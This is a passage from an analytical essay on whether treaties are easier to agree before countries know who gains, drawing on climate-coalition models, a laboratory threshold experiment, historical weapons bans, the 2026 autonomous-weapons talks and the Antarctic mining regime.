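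The reading fits what the framers wrote, but the arrangement may not suit a government in which the executive branch now makes much of the law. Vermeule grants that someone designing a constitution today might want to apply the veil rules to the executive instead. Ordinary legislation already does part of this. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids federal agencies to treat like cases differently without good reason, and courts allow agencies to make retroactive rules only when Congress has clearly authorised it.

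## Climate treaties signed before or after countries learn their costs

No court can make a country join a climate treaty or stay in one. In *Learning and international environmental agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) describe two opposing views of when countries should negotiate. The political scientist Oran Young argued that uncertainty makes agreement easier, because countries harden their positions once they know which of them will win and lose. The economist Richard Cooper thought that countries would act together on a shared problem only after they had resolved most of the uncertainty about it.

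### Treaties that hold without a court

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so each country would like the others to do the cutting. Economists call a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining. In their models, members usually choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

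Suppose each of three countries gains $2 million for every unit of emissions that any of them cuts. Cutting one unit costs a country $1 million, cutting two costs $4 million and cutting three costs $9 million. A country acting alone cuts one unit, since the second would cost it another $3 million and bring it only $2 million. With no treaty, the three countries cut three units in all, and each has a net gain of $5 million.

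If all three countries join a treaty, each unit is worth $6 million to the group, so each country cuts three units. Each gains $18 million from the nine units cut and pays $9 million for its own three, a net gain of $9 million. If one country leaves, it cuts one unit and the other two cut two each. The leaver then gains $10 million and pays $1 million, which is the same net gain, so the treaty is just barely self-enforcing.

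### Three countries that do not know their own gains

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, studied three countries that initially expect equal gains. The countries know the total gain but not how it will be divided, so their only uncertainty is distributive. Na and Shin found that all three join if they decide before learning their own gains. If they learn first, the full coalition always breaks up, leaving either two members or none.

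Suppose a unit will be worth $3 million to one country, $2 million to another and $1 million to the third, and each country is equally likely to be in any of these positions. Before they learn which position they hold, each expects a unit to be worth $2 million on average, so the calculation is the same as in the earlier case and all three join.

Once they know, the treaty would still have each country cut three units. The country with the smallest gain would get $9 million and pay $9 million, so it would break even. If it stayed out, the others would cut 2.5 units each, and it would come out $5.25 million ahead. It therefore leaves, and the middle country would then also do slightly better with no treaty than in a treaty of two. No other pair would keep a treaty either.

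| What the countries know when they decide whether to join | Who joins | Average gain per country |
|---|---|---|
| A unit will be worth $2 million to each on average | All three | $9.0 million |
| It is worth $3 million, $2 million and $1 million | Nobody | $4.8 million |
| It is worth $2.5 million, $2.5 million and $1 million | The two with equal gains | $6.8 million |

Na and Shin argue that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more alike before they learn their positions. An early treaty helps the countries in their model because they cut emissions more under it. It has no value to them as insurance, because they care only about average outcomes.

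However, an early treaty must hold once countries learn their gains. A country that signs and then learns that it has the smallest gain would be $5.25 million better off outside the treaty. In Na and Shin's early case, countries learn their gains only after making their cuts. The treaty would also hold if they learned them between signing and cutting, as long as no country could withdraw.

Payments between members could keep the late treaty together. If the country with the largest gain paid $6 million to the country with the smallest, their gains would be $12 million and $6 million, compared with the $11.25 million and $5.25 million they would get by leaving. The middle country would gain $9 million whether it stayed or left, so all three could stay even though everyone knew who had gained most.

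### More countries and a shared risk

The full coalition in Na and Shin's model depends on there being only three countries. Kolstad and Ulph point out that in models of this type, where all countries choose how much to cut at the same time, no treaty can have more than three members. In the example, a fourth member would gain $3 million by leaving, however many countries were outside. In a world of almost 200 countries, learning might then reduce the treaty from three members to two, which would hardly matter. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

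Kolstad and Ulph studied a different kind of ignorance, in which identical countries will all suffer the same damage but do not know whether it will be high or low. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, calls this systematic uncertainty, as opposed to distributional uncertainty.

Suppose ten countries each choose whether to pollute. Polluting is worth 1 to the country that does it and harms every country by the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55. Members of a treaty stop polluting only if the harm each would do to all the members combined is more than 1. The self-enforcing treaty is the smallest group that meets this condition, because if any member left, the others would start polluting again. It has seven members if the harm is 0.15 and two if it is 0.55.

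If the countries decide everything before they learn the harm, they use the average of 0.35, and three join. The world is then on average 17.5 worse off than if nobody polluted, compared with 25 if there were no treaty. If they learn the harm before they join, the average number of members rises to 4.5, but the average loss rises to 18.75. The treaty is largest when pollution does little harm and smallest when it does the most. If the countries join first and learn the harm before they choose whether to pollute, only two join and the average loss is 20.5. Kolstad and Ulph found that a larger and better treaty is also possible in this last case, but only if low harm is likely enough.

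Learning can therefore do harm even when it doesn't reveal which countries will win or lose. But this result depends on countries having only two choices. In the three-country example, countries can choose how much to cut, and learning about a shared risk helps them. If a unit of cuts is equally likely to be worth $1 million or $3 million to all three countries, they all join whichever value they learn. They cut less if it is $1 million and more if it is $3 million, and their average gain rises from $9 million to $11.25 million.

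Whether learning helps or hurts cooperation therefore depends on what the countries learn and what they can do about it. In Na and Shin's case, it hurts because countries that looked alike turn out to be different and do not compensate each other. In Kolstad and Ulph's, it hurts because the treaty gets smaller as the damage rises. Learning helps when countries share the same risk and can adjust their efforts to it. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, argue that ignorance helps only in exceptional conditions, and propose a mechanism that reduces the harm from learning and can even make learning beneficial.

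### Students who had to avoid a catastrophe

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of uncertainty about the stakes in a laboratory game. The 400 players, students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, were in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a large sum. The students did not know that the game was about the climate.

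Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. In the basic version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips and that each member would lose €15 if it fell short. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and in a fourth, both amounts were uncertain. A computerized spinning wheel settled the unknown amounts after the students had bought their chips.

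| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about how many chips the group needed ruined it. A student who knows that the group needs 150 chips, and expects the others to buy 135, will buy the last 15 for €6 to avoid losing €15. When the number needed is uncertain, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her, or €0.20 with the usual payment. The chip would cost her €1, so she leaves it to others, although it is worth €2 to the group.

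Students also kept their pledges more often when they knew the threshold. When they knew it, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one person in each bought far fewer. When they did not know it, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Most of the students disliked risk, but their attitude to risk had no detectable effect on what they did.

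All the students had the same chips and faced the same loss, so none of them was uncertain about their position relative to the others. The game is therefore not evidence against Na and Shin's result. It does show that two kinds of uncertainty about the stakes have very different effects. People can cooperate without knowing how bad a disaster will be, but they find it much harder when they do not know how much effort will prevent it.

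The amount of uncertainty also matters. In a later experiment, described in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

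Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in real climate talks. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognized a limit of 2 degrees Celsius of warming, but their voluntary pledges made it almost certain that the world would exceed it. The resemblance is suggestive, but the students in the experiment were all in the same position and could exchange only numbers, whereas governments differ greatly and can bargain for years.

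### Why a lasting treaty can be harder to negotiate

Climate treaties are meant to last for decades. Constitutional lawyers have argued that people are fairer when they make lasting agreements, because they cannot foresee their distant interests. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that durability can make them bargain harder.

Fearon, a political scientist, divides cooperation into two stages. Two states first choose between two deals, each state preferring a different one, and then have to keep the deal they chose. A state that cares more about the future is less likely to cheat in the second stage, since it would lose years of cooperation. But in the first stage it has less to lose by waiting and more to gain from getting the deal it prefers, because it gives more weight to the years the deal will last. So it holds out, hoping the other side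 will give in.

If the states do not settle at once, the average delay in Fearon's model is d / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)], where d is the yearly difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses every year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. In his example, d is 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent a year, so the average delay is one year. If r were 2 per cent, it would be five years.

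As evidence, Fearon cites rounds of world trade talks, which stalled over who would make concessions rather than over fear of cheating. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Border disputes can last for generations, while governments often agree quickly on short-term measures such as supporting a currency.

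Fearon calls this a preliminary test, since many other things affect how long talks last. His model also allows only two deals, and he concedes that the theoretical prediction is unclear when states can settle on a deal between the two. When many countries negotiate, a state that holds out also risks being left out. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s by suggesting that they might form their own free trade area.

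Fearon reaches a different conclusion from the lawyers because he assumes that states know from the start which deal they prefer. Suppose a treaty will last 30 years and one deal is worth $1 million a year more to France than the other. If France knows this will be true for all 30 years, it has $30 million to fight for. If it can see only five years ahead, and after that either deal might suit it better, it has $5 million to fight for. A longer treaty makes bargaining harder when countries can predict their interests over most of its life.

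### What the negotiators knew

Real climate negotiators have, at best, been only partly uncertain about who would win or lose from a treaty. They could not know exactly how much warming would damage their own countries decades later, but the governments of low-lying islands knew that rising seas threatened them, and oil exporters knew that emission cuts would threaten their income. Every government also had some idea of what cuts would cost its industries. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding emission limits for rich countries, telling senators in March 2001 that it could harm consumers. He also cited incomplete scientific knowledge, so uncertainty gave him a reason to refuse.

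The ozone negotiators also knew their positions, and each side asked for the rule that would cost it least. In the mid-1980s, the United States and several other countries had already banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and they wanted everyone to do the same. The European Community had capped its capacity to produce these chemicals and wanted a worldwide cap instead.

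Countries still agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute its success partly to restrictions on trade with countries that did not join. If a country would lose more from these restrictions than it would save by staying out, it wants to join as long as it expects the others to, even when it knows exactly what the treaty will cost.

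## Weapons bans agreed before the weapons were fielded

Governments have sometimes tried to ban a weapon before any army depends on it, when it is harder to tell who would gain from having it. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, argued over chemicals that their countries' factories were already making, so every government could estimate what a treaty would cost it. Some of these weapons bans have lasted for decades, and others failed within a few years. The successes may show that rivals agree more easily when nobody knows who will lead, or only that governments give up weapons they do not much want.

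Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare agreements from ancient bans on poison to the present and favour something close to the second explanation. In their view, governments mainly weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they find it, which can be because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately or could upset the balance between rivals. Bans also work better when the rule is simple, few countries have to agree and each can see whether the others are complying. All of these factors can apply even when governments know who is ahead.

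### When it matters who is ahead

Suppose two rival states can each spend $10 billion on a new weapon. One will end up ahead and gain from its lead, and the other will lose the same amount. If each has an even chance of leading, the possible gain and loss cancel out on average, so each has an expected loss of the $10 billion it spends. Both would therefore sign a ban, however valuable the lead was and even if neither minded risk.

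Suppose the parties already know who will be ahead. If the lead is worth $4 billion, the leader will still sign, because refusing would mean spending $10 billion to get it. If the lead is worth $50 billion, the leader nets $40 billion by refusing.

Not knowing who will lead therefore matters only when the lead is worth more than the weapon costs. A ban on a nearly useless weapon is weak evidence for the veil explanation, because the parties would probably have signed anyway. Even when the weapon is valuable, a ban requires both sides to be unsure whether they will lead. When the lead is worth $50 billion, a state that puts its own chance of leading above 60 per cent expects to do better without a ban, so if both governments are optimistic, both can refuse. If both states do sign, the one that could have led will later be tempted to renege.

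### Bombs from balloons

By the 1890s, armies had used balloons for observation on and off for a century, and Austria had tried to bomb Venice from unmanned ones in 1849. But balloons were hard to steer, and nobody could aim from them accurately. At the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, governments worried that balloons would drop bombs at random on undefended cities, so they banned launching projectiles and explosives from them for five years. They kept the ban short because they expected someone to build a steerable airship soon that could bomb more accurately.

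Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy and Russia were among the countries that ratified the ban. Britain refused. Lord Wolseley, who commanded its army, wanted to explore bombing from balloons because he thought better weapons could make up for a shortage of soldiers.

By the time of the second Hague conference, in 1907, the ban had expired and the Wright brothers had flown. France, Germany and Italy now opposed renewing it. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn, writing in 1910, attributed their opposition mainly to the progress each had made in aviation. Britain had also changed its mind and wanted the ban, because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. The conference adopted a renewal, but most of the leading military powers never ratified it. In November 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs in Libya during a war with Turkey, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had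 bombed enemy cities.

Aircraft had become more useful by 1907, which explains part of the change, but not why Britain moved in the opposite direction from France and Germany. Each government seems to have based its position on whether it expected to be ahead. Britain rejected the ban in 1899, when it expected to gain from bombing, and accepted it in 1907, when it expected to lose from bombing.

The 1899 Hague ban on dropping projectiles from balloons is the best evidence in the history of weapons bans that agreements are easier before the parties know who will win, though it is not very strong. The countries that signed gave up a weapon that hardly worked, and for only five years. The time limit let them reconsider when they knew more about aircraft, but by then they also knew more about who was winning. A longer ban would have bound them past that point, though France might have refused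 to sign it.

In 1907 the delegates also forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered aircraft. According to Scharre and Lamberth, rules that forbid a weapon only in some circumstances tend to break down in wartime. The delegates had also failed to foresee how poorly cities could defend themselves against air attack. Hitler held back from bombing British cities early in the Second World War, but Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear that Britain would do the same to Germany.

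### Bullets and poison gas

In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, intended for blowing up ammunition. Four years later the military had a version that could explode inside a person. Russia offered to give up such bullets if others did, and in 1868 governments meeting in St Petersburg banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

Russia already had exploding bullets, so its offer to ban them did not depend on uncertainty about who would benefit. An ordinary bullet will usually put a soldier out of action, and one that explodes inside him mostly adds to his suffering. Russia may also have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting the bullets widely. Britain, which relied on superior technology to make up for its small army, secured a clause that applied the ban only to wars between the signatories. All of them were European, so Britain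 could still use the bullets in its colonies. Armies today fire explosive ammunition below the ban's weight limit, mostly at equipment, but they have generally kept to the spirit of the ban by not using bullets meant to explode in the body.

The 1899 conference also banned expanding bullets, which Britain was making at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. Everyone could see that Britain would lose the most from the ban, and other delegations wanted it partly for that reason. Britain resisted, but by 1907 it had accepted the rule to protect its reputation. A country that knows it will lose from a rule may still accept it if enough others want it and the loss is small.

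The same conference banned projectiles designed solely to spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells had been made yet, and the American delegate Alfred Mahan objected that nobody could show they were crueller than other weapons. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain and France protested and then used gas themselves.

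Governments banned the use of gas again in 1925. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but they did not use gas in any significant way on the battlefield. (Japan used some against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust.) According to Scharre and Lamberth, armies in 1915 were desperate to break a stalemate and did not know whether gas would do it. By 1939 they knew that it would not decide the war and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. Not knowing how much gas could achieve gave Germany a reason to try it in 1915, and what the armies learned by using it strengthened the later ban.

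### Orbit and the seabed

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could both have put nuclear bombs into orbit. In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that the rockets that had launched his cosmonauts could carry other loads to any place on Earth. Two years later both governments told the United Nations that they would not station such weapons in space, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty made the promise legally binding. It bans countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, on the moon or anywhere else in space. It still allows missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

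Neither side could be sure who would lead in space ten years later. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person, while the United States had more long-range missiles and was spending heavily to overtake it in space. In principle, this partial uncertainty made it a good time for an agreement.

But neither side had much use for a bomb in orbit. It would pass over a given target only at certain times, and its owner would have to keep it working for years and then bring it down accurately. A missile in an underground silo could do the same job more cheaply. Each side gave up little and no longer had to worry about enemy bombs overhead, so even the side that was ahead would probably have signed. Scharre and Lamberth similarly attribute bans on weapons in new places, including the moon and Antarctica, to the low value of putting weapons there and the clarity of the rule.

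Nobody is known to have broken the ban, though the Soviet Union found a way around it. It tested a system that would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit of the Earth, so it could approach the United States from the south, which American radars did not cover. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty came into force, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the tests and said they did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed a small number of these missiles and retired them in the early 1980s, after the 1979 SALT II arms agreement had prohibited them.

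In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, but that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. An orbiting bomb is a clumsy way to attack a city, but it could destroy many of the satellites on which American forces rely. If the American account is right, the ban came under strain because a weapon that had seemed pointless in 1967 had become useful.

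A 1971 treaty similarly forbids countries from placing nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. It has held, but countries gave up little by signing it, because it does not restrict submarines, which can carry the same missiles and can also move and hide.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland began to campaign against blinding lasers in the 1980s. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and experts thought armies could also build lasers to blind enemy soldiers. The two countries brought a draft resolution to an international Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

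Blinding lasers were nearly ready by the time they were banned in 1995, although people often describe the ban as one on a future weapon. Early that year, manufacturers were advertising two types that could be used against people, one of them a Chinese model called the ZM-87. The United States had its own programme, which the Pentagon cancelled shortly before the conference that adopted the ban. No army had come to depend on the lasers. Their sudden appearance on the market seems to have helped the campaign for a ban, because ministries that had thought the danger remote began to take it seriously.

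Governments had a fair idea of who was ahead, and the United States agreed to the ban on blinding lasers even though it was among the leaders. The protocol prohibits only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use aiming lasers, which sometimes injure eyes by accident, and dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a dazzler puts a soldier out of action in much the same way, so armies lost almost nothing by giving up lasers that blind permanently. Portable blinding lasers would probably also have spread quickly to poorer armies, which could have used them against American pilots.

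Horror at blindness also helped bring about the ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross published a pamphlet linking lasers to the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and campaigners argued that blindness was an especially cruel injury that doctors could not treat. Scharre and Lamberth say it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed, but that the ban has worked remarkably well so far.

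| Ban | Stage of the weapon | Did the parties know who was ahead? | What the leaders gave up | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | In existence but not widely used | Yes, Russia had them | Little | Yes, in spirit |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Crude and inaccurate | No, though Britain expected to gain | Five years of an unproven weapon | Yes, until it expired |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Possible but never deployed | Only partly | Little | Yes, though the Soviet Union got around it |
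| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Possible but never deployed | Only partly | Little | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | On sale but not in general use | Largely | Little | Yes |

Military value explains most of this table. Only in the balloon case was there real doubt about who would lead in a weapon that soon became very valuable, and the main powers abandoned that ban once the doubt had gone. Five cases can't settle the matter, especially since governments reached agreement in all of them.

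Early bans have another advantage, which would hold even if everyone knew who would be best at making the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth note that governments find it easier to renounce a weapon before their armies rely on it and before it has advocates inside the military. But governments may hesitate to give up something whose value they don't yet know, and they are likely to guess wrong about how it will develop. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend basing early bans on a weapon's purpose, such as permanent blinding, and not on technical details. The Hague ban on gas failed partly because it specified a method of delivery.

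### Bargaining when one side already leads

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect other activities, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would destroy its bombs only once this system was working.

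The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then negotiate about control. The Americans would have had to give up their lead before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, as it was. Under the American plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Most of the commission backed Baruch's plan in December 1946, but it failed without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

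Both sides knew who led, and the lead was very valuable. They deeply distrusted each other, and historians disagree about whether either government expected its proposal to succeed. Uncertainty about who would lead might not have overcome that distrust, but because the leader was known, each side could see exactly what it would lose under the other's preferred order.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that countries can agree even when the winners are obvious. It allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them, while every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, all the members promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of the countries that agreed not to acquire the weapons also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Some countries did not want to commit permanently, so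 the treaty initially ran for 25 years. The members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The nuclear powers offered the others benefits for joining, much as the biggest winner could in the climate example, but these were partly promises about disarmament, and all five still have their weapons. The countries that most wanted a bomb did not accept the terms. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Scharre and Lamberth still count the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons among the more successful agreements.

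Rivals can also agree openly on unequal terms to save money. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battle fleet about three fifths the size of the American or British one, mainly because an arms race would have been expensive for all three. The treaty lasted until 1936, by which time Japan no longer wanted to be bound by the ratio.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose a target and attack it without anyone approving the strike. Governments have discussed rules for them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they also used to ban blinding lasers.

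It is uncertain how far autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield. For decades, navies have had guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, but there is less evidence for weapons that hunt people. In August 2026 Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans. Swissinfo mentions press reports of Ukrainian drones equipped with AI, but notes that a person may still have been in control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a coalition of campaigners cited growing reports that armies were already testing and deploying these systems. This evidence would put autonomous weapons roughly where lasers were in 1995, or somewhat further along.

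But armies value autonomy far more than they valued blinding lasers. A drone that needs no pilot can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, and one person can launch many of them. Armies also have no equivalent of the dazzler that would give them most of the benefit without the part people object to. Scharre and Lamberth add that AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, so a simple rule is hard to find and many countries would have to comply. They compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge by nineteenth-century states to fight without industry. They think governments could still restrict particular uses.

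The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, according to the UN record. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final text no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, or whether they are predictable and reliable. If a treaty followed the same lines, it would mainly govern how armies use these weapons in war, which is the kind of rule that failed for aircraft and submarines.

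The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a rulebook, and Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries support binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed them. The meeting ended in a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

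As in the 1907 division over aircraft, the countries that expect to lead refuse to be bound. But the talks also failed to produce a treaty in their early years, when the weapons were much less advanced. If not knowing who would lead were enough to produce agreement, governments should have found it easier to agree then. The likely reason they did not is that the United States and Russia already expected to be among the leaders, even if neither could say which of them would be ahead.

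Countries can leave a ban they have signed when their situation changes. ThePrint reports that the 2026 talks took place as European countries were leaving the treaty against landmines because of threats from Russia. They had given up the mines when they felt safer.

Supporters of a treaty could now go to the UN General Assembly, which can act without consensus. In one of its committees in October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". A General Assembly treaty could come sooner, but the countries that make most of the weapons could decline to sign it. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that a ban could hardly count as a success without the countries that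 produce or use the weapon.

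## Sharing Antarctica and the deep seabed before anyone could exploit them

A rule for sharing a resource, like a ban on a weapon, achieves little if the countries able to exploit it stay outside the agreement. More than 170 countries have joined the treaty under which an international authority controls mining on the deep ocean floor. The United States has not, and in late 2026 it was deciding whether to let a company mine there without the authority's permission. Antarctica has so far avoided a similar dispute. Governments wrote the first rules for both places before anyone knew what the minerals were worth, but they had very different ideas about who would be able to mine them.

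### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom each claimed part of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and kept the option of making their own. According to the historian Beck, John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought that "fear of chaos" over the claims was a principal reason for the Antarctic Treaty.

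Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken anybody's claim. Before 1959, Argentina could hope that a new hut would count as evidence of ownership, but afterwards it had no legal reason to build one. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counted 56 parties.

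The claimants knew which land they wanted, so they knew a good deal about their own interests. But they did not know whether the land was worth anything, or who would win if a court or a war settled the matter. They also left minerals out of the treaty, because nobody had found a deposit worth mining and a rule about who could charge for mining would have reopened the question of who owned the land.

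A model of trade agreements suggests why leaving questions unsettled can help. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models two parties whose agreement favours one of them. They learn which one only as disputes arise, and either can leave at any time. In related work, Bowen finds that a party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the other is favoured. Vague terms therefore make agreements last longer, because the parties learn more slowly, while a clear precedent can end an agreement early. The Antarctic Treaty's members have never ruled on whose claim is better, so no claimant has learned that it is losing. The comparison is loose, since the model was built for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which do rule on disputes.

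### When a review date makes signing possible

The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, though many people believe it was due to expire in 1991. *Peaceful Purposes Only*, a newspaper report printed the day after the signing, said that after 30 years any party could call a conference to review how the treaty was working. Only members with a vote had this right, and the 30 years ran from June 1961, when the treaty took effect. A majority at the conference could propose a change, but every voting member had to ratify it. If that had not happened within two years, any member could give notice and leave two years later.

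Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains why governments want such clauses. In her model, countries expect to gain from an agreement but learn only from experience how the gains will be divided. The less they know at the start, the more they want a time limit and the option to renegotiate.

Suppose a treaty will bring two countries a combined $10 million a year for 60 years. One will gain $16 million a year and the other will lose $6 million, with each equally likely to be the one that gains. A review would let them switch to an even split of $5 million each.

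| Terms | Favoured country's total | Other country's total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $960 million | −$360 million | $300 million |
| Review after 30 years | $630 million | −$30 million | $300 million |
| Review after 10 years | $410 million | $190 million | $300 million |

The average is the same in every row, but a cautious government might refuse the first treaty and sign either of the others. It would also be less tempted to break those, because it would have less to lose by waiting.

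The example depends on the favoured country agreeing to an even split at the review. It will agree if the other country can leave and the treaty is worth nothing to either alone, since $5 million a year is better than zero. If the favoured country could collect the $16 million by itself, the review would give the other country no leverage.

Frequent reviews are not always better. Koremenos points out that outcomes vary partly for reasons unconnected with the agreement, which she calls noise. A country that has had three bad years may blame the treaty for bad luck, so it may learn little from an early review. Renegotiating also takes time and effort. Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013) notes that countries will abuse exits that are too easy but may refuse to sign if exits are too hard.

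A long wait suited Antarctica, where five or ten years would have taught the members very little. It also let a claimant tell its voters that it had not permanently signed away its territory. Nobody asked for a review when 1991 came, and by then the members had found another way to handle the subject they had left out.

### From mining rules to a mining ban

Oil prices soared in 1973, the same year a drilling ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea. The treaty's members agreed to hold off mining while they negotiated rules for it, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. No company could have explored an area in detail until every member of a new commission agreed to open it.

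The convention could not take effect without all seven claimants, and in May 1989 Australia refused to sign. France soon joined it. An Argentine ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula that January, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had polluted the coast of Alaska in March. Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, also disliked that the convention guaranteed Australia no royalties from land it claimed. Negotiators had spent six years on a bargain over sharing the proceeds, but a claimant that expected more from its own position could block it.

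The members then agreed on a simpler protocol, signed in Madrid in October 1991, which forbids all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban treats claimants and non-claimants alike, and nobody has to decide who collects the money.

The United States had held out that summer because it thought the ban would be too hard to lift. It accepted after the others offered a way out. From 2048, any voting member can call for a review. If a conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years, any member can announce that it is leaving. This fits Koremenos's argument well, since the United States did not know what Antarctic minerals would be worth in 50 years and signed only once it could reconsider. But it gave up very little in the meantime. Nobody can yet mine under Antarctic ice at a profit, so no country has had a strong reason to break the ban.

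### The common heritage of mankind

Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of the Pacific floor, several kilometres down. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national limits should be the "common heritage of mankind", with an international agency to manage it. He thought the agency could be earning about $6 billion a year by 1975, much of it for poor countries.

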